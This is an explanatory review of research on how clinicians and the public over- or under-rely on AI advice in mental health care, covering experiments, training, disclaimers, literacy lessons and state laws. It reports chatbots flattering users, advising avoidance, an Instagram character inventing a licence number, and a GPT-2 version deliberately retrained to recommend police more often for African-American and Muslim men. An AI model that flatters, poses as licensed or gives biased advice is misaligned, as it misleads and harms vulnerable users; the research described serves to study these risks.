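Undertrust lowered the clinicians' scores more than overtrust did. A clinician who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667, and one who accepted all the good recommendations and chose unaided when the recommendation was bad would have scored about 0.79, or (2 × 1 + 0.357) / 3. The clinicians averaged 0.356 with recommendations available. Their caution was understandable, because Jacobs and colleagues attributed each recommendation to a different model, so participants could not learn how reliable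 any one model was.

Clinicians who said they knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity were slightly less accurate and slightly more confident. These are correlations based on self-ratings, but they suggest that a course could teach clinicians to ignore AI without teaching them to tell good advice from bad.

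Clinicians' first impressions partly determine which AI advice they accept. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students triage recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their initial diagnosis, and those who claimed more expertise were especially sceptical of recommendations that didn't. This scepticism protects patients when the clinician is right, but it may also lead a mistaken clinician to reject good advice. Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, also found a preference for human over AI decision support in depression care.

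### Prescriptive and descriptive advice in an emergency

The wording of advice can change how readily people follow it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. For each emergency, the researchers randomly varied whether the man was Caucasian or African-American, and whether the summary described him as Muslim or didn't mention his religion.

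Some participants decided alone, and others had advice from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had retrained one version on just 2,000 short sentences so that it suggested calling the police far more often for African-American and Muslim men. GPT-2's advice was either prescriptive, recommending that the participant call the police, or descriptive, only flagging the call for risk of violence.

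The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a higher ratio means they called the police more readily. For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of Caucasian men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 40% of African-American men.

| Odds of calling the police | No AI | Biased AI, prescriptive | Biased AI, descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
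| African-American compared with Caucasian men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| AI suggested the police, compared with when it did not | – | 2.82 | 0.87 |

Only the ratios for prescriptive advice were statistically significant. Clinicians showed no bias when they decided alone, but their decisions became biased when the biased model gave them prescriptive advice. Non-experts reacted in much the same way (1.55 and 1.72 in the first two rows), so clinical experience gave little protection.

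It is less certain that descriptive wording removes the bias. The confidence interval for African-American men in the last column runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with prescriptive advice. The evidence that wording affects obedience is much stronger, because the intervals for the two figures in the bottom row (1.81 to 4.40 and 0.57 to 1.33) don't overlap.

However, softer wording also weakened the effect of advice from another version of the model, which suggested the police equally often for all groups. This version's prescriptive advice multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while its flags multiplied them by only 1.57. Therapy software that flags a client's remark about being a burden, and leaves the decision to the therapist, may therefore prevent some unnecessary emergency calls, but therapists may also disregard some warnings that they should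 have acted on.

### Mammograms, brain scans and a trial of trained physicians

The largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

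These figures exaggerate what would happen in a clinic. As Sánchez points out, systems in clinical use make far fewer errors, and no patient depended on the readings. The figures also compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so part of the gap comes from readers losing the help of right suggestions.

A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Inexperienced readers working alone judged the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of one set of readings, but in only 23.3% when AI had falsely marked an aneurysm on the same scans. Very experienced readers were unaffected, but the study had just nine readers.

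Sánchez also describes an experiment on errors of omission, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is the closest parallel to the session note that leaves out the remark about suicide, because the readers usually detected these cancers without the software.

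*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One randomly assigned group saw the model's real recommendations, while the other saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

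Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases they affected. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

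The trial does not show that the course failed, because it included no untrained physicians, who might have done even worse. It also had no group working without AI, so it does not show that physicians given flawed advice would have done better with no AI advice.

Clinicians may over-rely on human advice as well as on AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. A therapist can also follow a mistaken supervisor, but a supervisor's mistakes affect a few trainees, while a widely used program can repeat the same mistake in thousands of clinics.

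### When there is no agreed right answer

A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right, but Jacobs and colleagues had to rely on expert consensus to judge antidepressant choices. The clinicians' unaided score of 0.357 suggests that practising prescribers may differ considerably from such a panel. Much of psychotherapy lacks even an expert consensus. Suppose AI suggests challenging a client's belief that her colleagues despise her, the therapist does so, and the client stops coming. The advice may have been wrong, or right but too early, or she may have been about to leave anyway.

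This makes over-reliance in therapy hard to measure and deprives therapists of feedback. A radiologist may learn within weeks that the software missed a tumour, but a therapist may never find out that a suggestion was poor, and so has no reason to trust the software less.

Therapists have some advantages over the radiologists in Dratsch's study, who had only an image. Therapists know the client from many hours of conversation, and they can try a suggestion tentatively and drop it if the client objects. The size of the effect in radiology is therefore no guide to its size in therapy, which could be smaller or larger.

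Some of a therapist's tasks have checkable answers. A recording shows whether the client mentioned suicide, and a questionnaire shows whether he reported a phobia. Researchers could plant errors in such material and count how many of them therapists miss, much as Dratsch's team did with mammograms. These answers are also quick to check. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a clinician can verify its output quickly, such as a marked spot on an image, and helps less when checking a conclusion takes as much thought as reaching it. No study has tested this idea directly, but if it is right, software that points to a passage in the transcript would help more than software that writes the case formulation.

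### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Sánchez reports that, in colonoscopies done without AI, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after.

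Van Zyl calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that AI support can weaken unaided performance, and warns that diagnostic tools could do the same to psychologists. Sánchez is more cautious, because the patients may have differed between the two periods and the study did not follow the endoscopists for longer. Nobody has shown a comparable loss among therapists. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a narrower and more repetitive skill than therapy, and therapists who use AI only for notes still practise listening and responding in sessions.

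Relying on AI may harm trainees more than experienced clinicians. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, use "deskilling" for the loss of an ability that a clinician once had, and "never-skilling" for a trainee's failure to develop it. Trainee therapists have to decide what mattered in a session when they write their own notes. If they only edit AI drafts, they may get less practice at this, which would make them worse at noticing what a draft leaves out. This is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about how people learn, not on any study that has followed trainee therapists.

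### What courses and guidance teach

Many clinicians want training in AI, and educators have begun to supply it. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, teaching material for the National Health Service, warns against accepting AI's output uncritically because it matches one's intuition, and against rejecting it without proper thought because it doesn't. Material on the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board's website tells therapists that they may become overconfident in AI or rely on it too much. *An AI Perspective on Counseling Supervision* advises counsellors and their supervisors to check AI-generated content for accuracy and completeness, and to be careful about trusting AI to assess suicide risk.

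To check that a drafted session note is complete, a therapist needs something to compare it with. She can first list the three or four things she would least want to lose, including anything about risk, and then look for each one in the draft.

Some educators recommend that trainees state their own diagnostic reasoning before they look at the AI's, as in DEFT-AI, a supervision method that Liu and colleagues describe. This order should keep trainees from using the AI's answer as the starting point for their own.

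The evidence that clinicians should form their own judgment before seeing the AI's is weaker than the popularity of this advice suggests. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. On final diagnoses and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

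The AI in that trial was usually right, scoring almost 90% alone, so physicians had little to lose by starting from its answer. The trial therefore doesn't show how well making their own diagnosis first protects physicians when the AI is wrong. A separate problem was that, in a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list repeated all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician entered them first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A therapist who wants a second opinion should therefore write down her own view but keep it out of the prompt.

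Delaying advice can also lead people to ignore it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, 2026), people saw AI advice only when they asked for it or when it conflicted with their own decision. They followed both wrong and correct advice less often.

To protect confidentiality, *An AI Perspective on Counseling Supervision* recommends obtaining consent before using AI in counselling or supervision, storing and sending data securely, and settling who owns the data and when it will be deleted. A therapist who describes a difficult case to an ordinary chatbot is sending a client's story to a company, and unusual details may identify the client even without a name. The recommended precautions protect privacy but don't make the AI's output more accurate, so a securely stored note can still omit a client's remark about suicide.

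### Asking a patient about chatbots

Clinicians can also use their knowledge of AI to correct a patient's over-reliance, if the patient tells them about it. In a health advisory, the American Psychological Association (2025) stated that generative AI chatbots were not created to deliver mental health care, although people often use them for it. The association has since surveyed psychologists and published a guide for patients. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) summarises its advice, which includes verifying a chatbot's recommendations and limiting use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or social contact. epocrates tells clinicians to ask about chatbot use and to watch for dependency and for distorted thinking that the chatbot reinforces.

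A woman in treatment for panic attacks might begin to look tired and cancel plans. If her therapist asks, "You're not using ChatGPT for this, are you?", the easiest answer is no. The therapist could instead mention that many people now talk to chatbots about their worries, and ask whether she has ever tried it. In KSJD's *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* (2026), the psychiatrist Tom Insel explains that people often tell chatbots things they are afraid of being judged for, such as thoughts of suicide. The patient may not say more if the therapist looks alarmed at her first answer.

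The woman says she talks to ChatGPT most nights. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* recommends starting with what the patient wants from the tool. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America suggests asking which chatbot she uses, how often and at what hours, what they talk about, how she feels afterwards, and whether it is replacing anything. It turns out that she wakes at two and, instead of ringing her sister as she used to, asks ChatGPT whether her racing heart is dangerous. She feels calmer for half an hour and then asks again.

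The therapist learns more from these answers than from a yes or no. The woman turns to the chatbot for reassurance that never lasts, much as Hailey did, and she is losing sleep and company as a result. The therapist then asks whether any of the conversations have been unhelpful, a question that Saba and Weeks recommend in Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026). The woman recalls that ChatGPT once told her to stay off trains until she felt ready. The therapist can correct this advice, because it encourages avoidance.

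Saba and Weeks also suggest that therapists ask patients whether they would like to hear about the risks. One is privacy, since many AI companies train their models on users' conversations. Another is flattery. Insel calls confiding in a chatbot "the opposite of therapy" because a chatbot affirms people instead of challenging them as therapy does. A patient who has just admitted to confiding in one every night might hear that phrase as a reprimand. The therapist could instead say that ChatGPT tends to agree with its users and ask whether the patient has noticed this.

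They can then turn the association's advice into a plan. The woman will leave her phone in another room at night, try her sister first when she is frightened in the evening, and check with her therapist or doctor before acting on any suggestion about medication or avoiding places. She can still use ChatGPT to plan the short train journeys that are part of her treatment, because a complete ban might deprive her of useful help or lead her to stop mentioning that she uses it. The therapist also asks directly about suicidal thoughts, makes sure she knows whom to call in an emergency, and returns to the subject a few weeks later.

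All of this is expert advice, and no trial appears to have tested whether such conversations reduce patients' reliance on bad advice or make patients more open afterwards. The nearest evidence is the case of the 19-year-old whose care team discussed his chatbot with him over four weekly sessions, but his medication changed at the same time.

### Knowledge, confidence and errors

A training course can increase clinicians' knowledge of language models and their confidence without making patients safer, because clinicians may still approve a faulty note. In Everett's trial, the share of physicians open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after they tried the system. Almost all of them said its recommendations increased their confidence, but neither figure measures whether they could recognise a bad recommendation.

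Few studies of training measure errors, and those that do often lack the right comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with 60 physicians, but all of them had training in AI, so the trial can't isolate the training's effect. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked through a case with a chatbot. The paper notes that researchers have rarely evaluated automation bias at this stage of medical education.

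There is some evidence that a simple warning helps. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with a biased AI system and then without it. A warning that the AI could make mistakes reduced how much of its bias they adopted. But sorting samples in an online task is very different from reviewing a session note at the end of a working day, when the clinician may have received the warning months earlier.

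No trial appears to have randomly assigned psychotherapists to AI training or no training and then counted their mistakes. Such a trial would need to plant errors of both kinds, such as a wrong treatment recommendation and a note that omits a remark about suicide. It would also need plenty of sound advice, because otherwise a course that only makes therapists suspicious could appear to work.

A therapist might receive 80 sound and 20 unsound suggestions from an AI. Before a training course, she follows ten of the unsound ones and refuses eight of the sound ones. Afterwards, she follows only four of the unsound ones but refuses 24 of the sound ones. Her over-reliance rate has fallen from 50% to 20%, but her total number of mistakes has risen from 18 to 28. Because she follows six fewer unsound suggestions but refuses 16 more sound ones, the course helps only if following an unsound suggestion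 does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as refusing a sound one. That may well be true for suicide risk, but it almost certainly isn't for the choice of a relaxation exercise.

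## Correcting public expectations

A clinician can correct a patient's view of a chatbot only if the patient mentions it. Hao Yu's team found that most of the young Americans who ask AI for mental health advice have not told any adult, so corrections have to reach them on the screen, at school or through rules on what companies may claim. A correction can also go too far and replace overtrust with undertrust.

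### "This is an AI" notices

The simplest remedy is to remind users that they are talking to a machine. New York and California are among the states asking companies to add such reminders, according to the Milwaukee radio station WUWM (2026). Reminders would help if people overtrusted chatbots because they mistook them for humans.

Few people seem to mistake a chatbot for a human. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Of those who saw no label identifying it as AI, 98% knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw one. Nearly three in ten people in the unlabelled group remembered a label that had never appeared. A different notice told people something they could not see for themselves, that the chatbot was meant to persuade, and this made it less persuasive.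 The equivalent for mental health might be a notice that chatbots tend to agree with their users, but the experiment did not test this.

People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is artificial. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about teenagers' use of AI companions. Some users felt guilt, obligation or grief towards a companion they knew was not a person. People with strong feelings are more likely to post about them, so the posts can't show how common this is.

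In an opinion paper, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated (described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). Someone who talks to a chatbot because they have nobody to call may be reminded of their isolation when they read "I am not human." The argument is plausible but untested, and they don't reject reminders altogether. They want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them, according to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works.

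### Warnings about what a chatbot cannot do

A warning can be more useful if it describes the chatbot's limits. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 768 college students in China to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and where to find help. Some students read that it was no substitute for diagnosis, psychotherapy or crisis care, and that they should contact a professional if their distress was severe or urgent. Others read a promise to protect their privacy, and the rest read either both messages or neither. The table shows their average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

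| | Neither message | Privacy promise | Warning about limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to over-rely on the chatbot | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Would seek professional help if needed | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| Would use the chatbot as a supplement | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |

The warning lowered students' own estimate of their over-reliance by 0.44 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. They also became slightly more willing to use the chatbot for suitable purposes.

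These answers may overstate the warning's effect. Students read that they should contact a professional if their distress was severe and were then asked whether they would, so some may have repeated what they had just read. No student received bad advice or had to decide whether to follow it. The privacy promise also made students more willing to use the chatbot, even though the chatbot was imaginary. A false promise about a real product might well have the same effect.

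Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller explanation works better than the one-line warning most chatbots display. They showed 500 US adults five conversations in which GPT-5.2 answered questions about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below the conversations. The other four groups first worked through cards that each described a risk, gave an example and explained why the chatbot's reply was unsuitable. The cards covered either general risks of AI or risks specific to health, and two of the groups also learned how language models produce answers.

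The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a fall of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones did. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference. But people who saw the cards were no more confident about when to rely on AI. Many wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

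Zhou and colleagues see the cards as a way to correct overtrust. However, they did not measure whether anyone followed bad advice, and people who saw only the standard line already rated their trust near the middle of the scale. This makes it hard to tell whether the cards brought the average person's trust closer to the right level or pushed it too low.

The case for a correction is stronger among people who knew little about AI. In the group that saw only the standard line, those with the least understanding of language models trusted them most and were most certain they knew when to rely on them. The cards reduced both their trust and their certainty, bringing them closer to better-informed participants. This result comes from an exploratory analysis that measured knowledge of AI with just two questions, so it needs to be replicated.

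The cards also worked better for some uses than others. Zhou and colleagues asked how comfortable people would be using AI for each purpose, compared with an ordinary web search.

| Purpose | Change in preference for AI over search (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Help with an impairment or condition | −0.30 |
| Medical questions | −0.29 |
| Therapeutic support | −0.25 (borderline) |
| Healthy living | −0.11 (not significant) |
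| Emotional companionship | −0.07 (not significant) |

People preferred AI to a search only for companionship, and they did so whether or not they had seen the cards. This is reasonable, because a list of web pages offers little companionship. But it means a warning about factual errors may do little to help someone like the 19-year-old, whose overtrust concerned his relationship with Noah as well as the facts.

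Some participants decided that the risks applied to other people. One was not worried personally but had "concern for others". Another suspected that the bad examples didn't match their own experience because "I pay $20 a month for Chat GPT". Polls have also found that people tend to think better of their own use of AI than of everyone else's, and a general warning makes it easy for them to keep thinking so.

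### What people do after a disclaimer

A disclaimer may matter less than the advice it accompanies. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 chatbot replies about common health problems. Seven of the replies included a disclaimer. Depending on the reply, 50% to 89% of people would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and 41% to 88% when there wasn't.

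The 89% who would have sought a second opinion had read a reply that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", followed by a disclaimer. But almost as many would have sought one after a wrong answer about a rash, which had no disclaimer. In both cases most people could see that the advice was bad. They had more trouble with a reply that attributed a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration, and 36% thought that reply was accurate. A disclaimer would be most useful for plausible mistakes like this one.

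The study cannot show how well a disclaimer would work there. Denecke and Gabarron did not compare the same reply with and without a disclaimer, the disclaimers differed in wording, and everyone saw the replies in the same order.

A disclaimer can also make a chatbot seem honest. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage because users may trust a system more realistically when it discloses its limits. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers can create overconfidence, but that study had only 52 respondents, mostly young, highly educated and comfortable with technology, and relied on their own ratings. The effect probably depends on what the disclaimer says. "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help users spot a mistake, whereas "this chatbot cannot tell whether you are in danger" identifies a task for which they need someone else.

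### Fewer mistakes or just less trust?

Trust ratings cannot show whether a warning helps people reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, measured over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice among 400 people in the United States. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right or wrong at random, and then answered again. Some saw the plain advice, while others saw it with a disclaimer that they should verify it, with uncertain words highlighted in red, or with the final answer removed so they had to work it out from the reasoning. The table shows the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, counting only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

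| Logic questions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Final answer removed | 37% | 42% |

The disclaimer, the highlighting and removing the answer all made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Highlighting and removing the answer also seemed to make people less likely to follow correct advice, but those effects were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved people's ability to follow correct advice more often than wrong advice.

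This is the best evidence that a simple disclaimer can do more than lower trust. But when the same participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, none of the three changes reliably helped them tell good advice from bad. The logic questions were also well suited to a disclaimer, because participants had already attempted each question, could earn a bonus for a correct answer, and had all the information they needed to check the AI's reasoning. Hailey had no way to check ChatGPT's opinion on whether her new partner was losing interest.

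Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes. Each participant in their study saw only a few replies, whereas someone who talks to a chatbot every night may see the same line thousands of times. A warning that appears only when the conversation turns to medication or suicide would be harder to ignore, and Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the message at such moments. But the chatbot must recognise those moments, which the models tested in 2024 did unevenly.

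### AI literacy in schools and among patients

Many researchers recommend better public education about AI. Unlike a warning, which has to work in a few seconds, a lesson can give people time to practise. The psychologist Xiaochen Luo and the computer scientist Smita Ghosh call for such education in Santa Clara University's *Can AI really care*, after analysing Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy. They found little scepticism, and many users thought ChatGPT was less likely than a therapist to be biased or make errors. The users in Aghakhani and Rezapour's larger set of posts were more cautious, so the need for lessons may vary considerably between groups.

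Teaching people about AI doesn't always reduce overtrust. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned students in their last year of high school to a control group or a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this rate, and it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations, according to a University of Warwick summary of the study.

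A longer, more practical lesson had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for pupils aged about 13 to 15. The pupils learned why language models can give incomplete or wrong answers. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out important information.

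Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% among pupils who had not attended. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and they scored slightly higher on the problems. The two groups accepted good prompts about equally often (74.4% and 79.2%), which suggests that the workshop did not simply make pupils suspicious of everything.

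Practice may explain why the workshop succeeded where the text failed, but the two studies differed in many other ways, including the pupils' ages and the tasks. The French study has a weaker design. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and the analysis left out 46 of the 162 pupils, mostly because they missed the test session or did not finish the test. The researchers tested the pupils only two days after the workshop, too soon to show whether the new habits would last.

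The larger problem for mental health is that Clerc and colleagues' workshop did not teach or test how to recognise sycophancy, when to avoid AI altogether, or how to check facts against other sources. A teenager who can write a better prompt about photosynthesis may still believe a chatbot that says her friends don't deserve her. Asking more follow-up questions could even make matters worse, since Hailey asked many.

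The Hong Kong students' exercise with emotional messages came closer to real use, but it left some thinking the chatbot understood them. A lesson for this purpose might have students describe the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and see whether the chatbot supports both. They would see the sycophancy for themselves.

There is even less evidence from patients, and the clearest example is the 19-year-old's sessions with his care team. Unlike pupils, a patient in a manic episode may know all about chatbots' flaws but be unable to apply that knowledge, so the best time to teach it is probably when the patient is well.

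### A proposal for lessons inside the chatbot

In 2025, Soraya Anvari and Rina Wehbe of Dalhousie University in Canada proposed putting the lessons in the chatbot itself. Anvari and Wehbe (2025), in *Therapeutic AI and the Hidden Risks of Over-Disclosure*, describe a layer of software that runs on the user's own device and examines each message before and after it goes to the language model. It has three parts:

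- The Prompt Coach looks for vague messages and suggests clearer ones, for example by asking whether the user wants to focus on stress, relationships or pressure from studying. It gives fewer hints as the user improves.
- The Disclosure Monitor sorts messages into safe, personal and high-risk. If a message names a friend, it asks whether the user wants to rephrase it. If a message suggests a crisis, it displays links to helplines or other support.
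- The Transparency Engine explains in plain language what data the system collects and stores, when the user asks about privacy or raises a sensitive subject.

The proposal's main advantage is that this software would respond as the user types, whereas a school lesson may be years old by the time someone needs it. The software would also reach people who have no therapist or teacher to ask.

Anvari and Wehbe propose a test of the idea but report no results. People without a clinical condition would use a chatbot with and without the lessons, in 10- to 15-minute sessions over several weeks. Researchers would then measure how clear the users' messages were, how much personal information they shared, and how much they trusted and understood the system.

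This proposal deals mainly with privacy and prompts and would not address over-reliance. A user could learn to write clearly, leave out every name and still follow bad advice about medication. Anvari and Wehbe also hope that transparency will build trust, but that would be a success only if the chatbot deserved it, and an honest explanation of data storage does not make its advice sounder.

The interruptions could also upset users. Someone who has just typed a painful confession might feel rebuffed by a message asking whether they would like to rephrase it. The people Tang and colleagues interviewed were hurt when chatbots declined to continue, and a badly timed lesson may feel much the same.

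### Informing, consulting and sharing decisions

Notices and lessons convey experts' existing views to the public. Public engagement can also let patients tell experts what they need and what experts have misunderstood. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein distinguished informing and consulting people from giving them real power over a decision. She considered the first two token gestures without a guarantee that anyone would act on what people said.

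Tang and colleagues' study is a good example of consultation. They surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about what happens when a chatbot refuses to help, then interviewed 16 of them. The professionals rated refusals slightly more helpful than the users did (4.07 versus 3.64 on a seven-point scale), though the groups were too small to establish a real difference. Across both groups, people thought refusals helped more in the long term than in the first few hours.

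The participants wanted early warning of a chatbot's limits, more effort to find out what the user meant, kinder wording, referrals suited to the person, and some support afterwards, but they did not ask for chatbots that never refuse. These requests point to a failing that a test of safety rules could easily miss, because a chatbot that replies to any mention of despair with a phone number may follow its rules perfectly and still leave the user feeling abandoned. However, the participants were commenting on ideas that the researchers had drawn up from the survey, and no AI company has to adopt the resulting recommendations.

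Co-design gives people a larger role because they help shape a product or lesson instead of only reacting to it. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) applies this approach to a group whose expectations may differ from the average. In Pew's survey, Black and Asian American adults were more positive than White adults about chatbots for loneliness and depression, so a warning written for the average American may not address what young adults of color expect. Involving them should help reveal their expectations, but helping to design one research project gives them no power over the companies whose chatbots they use.

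A binding public vote on how a health service uses AI therapy would be a much stronger form of engagement, but nobody seems to have tried one. Official consultations come closer to real decisions than research projects do. The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, for instance, hear public comments before giving advice, but neither the public nor the committees make the final decision.

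Engagement probably does little to correct expectations directly, since a project with 16 participants can change the minds of at most 16 people. Others benefit only if the project leads to a better chatbot, warning or rule. Engagement is more useful for detecting undertrust, which experts worried about safety may overlook. For example, they might miss the opposition to a ban among the patients in *A Conditional Companion*.

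### Rules on what companies may claim

A rule against misleading claims deals directly with one source of people's expectations, and does not depend on users reading a warning.

Marketing can undermine a disclaimer. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon point out that Woebot's website included a disclaimer that the chatbot had no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and should "not replace clinical care". The same site also included the claim that "traditional mental health care is not always there when it's needed" and presented Woebot as support that could eliminate waiting lists. Each statement may be defensible alone, but together they encourage readers to treat the chatbot as a replacement for clinical care.

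Several US states passed laws in 2025 that restrict such claims or the services themselves. The table summarises four states' laws as passed.

| State | AI therapy | Titles and claims | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act) | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; they may use AI for support tasks, but not to make therapeutic decisions | Companies may not advertise AI as therapy | Professionals need written consent to use AI when they record or transcribe a session |
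| Nevada (Assembly Bill 406) | Companies may not offer AI designed to provide professional mental health care | Companies may not present AI as a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist | No general notice to chatbot users |
| Utah (House Bill 452) | Allowed, with limits on advertising and on the sale of users' data | Developers who document their safety practices gain some legal protection | Chatbots must state that they are AI before first use, after a week's absence and when asked |
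| California (Assembly Bill 489 and Senate Bill 243) | No general ban | AI may not use words that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice | Companion chatbots must identify themselves as AI if users could reasonably be misled |

California's rule on titles addresses the clearest abuse, in which an Instagram character invented a licence number. Someone who asks whether a chatbot is a licensed therapist should get a true answer. The disclosure rules in Utah and California probably do less to correct expectations, because nearly everyone already knows that a chatbot is AI. California's law on companion chatbots also requires a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which may protect users more than disclosure does.

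Laws in Illinois and Nevada go further and carry a greater risk of undertrust. A company that has tested a therapy chatbot in trials may be unable to offer it as treatment there without a licensed professional in charge. Residents can still discuss the same problems with ChatGPT, which is not marketed as therapy. The laws may therefore push some people from a product designed for mental health to one that is not. Defenders of the laws can reply that trials with staff on hand don't justify unsupervised treatment.

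Whether the FDA reviews a product also depends heavily on what its maker claims. Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness, but the FDA does not regulate most low-risk products for general wellness. A company can therefore often avoid review by claiming that its product reduces stress, not that it treats depression, even if its users are depressed. The FDA had not authorised any mental health device that uses generative AI by November 2025, when it asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to evaluate such devices.

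Rules on claims could also mislead people. Most participants in Benda's survey already assumed that somebody had checked a hospital's AI. People who hear that the state now regulates AI therapy may likewise assume that any chatbot still available is safe. Researchers could test this by comparing people's beliefs before and after a law takes effect, or between neighbouring states with different laws.

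### The cost of lowering expectations

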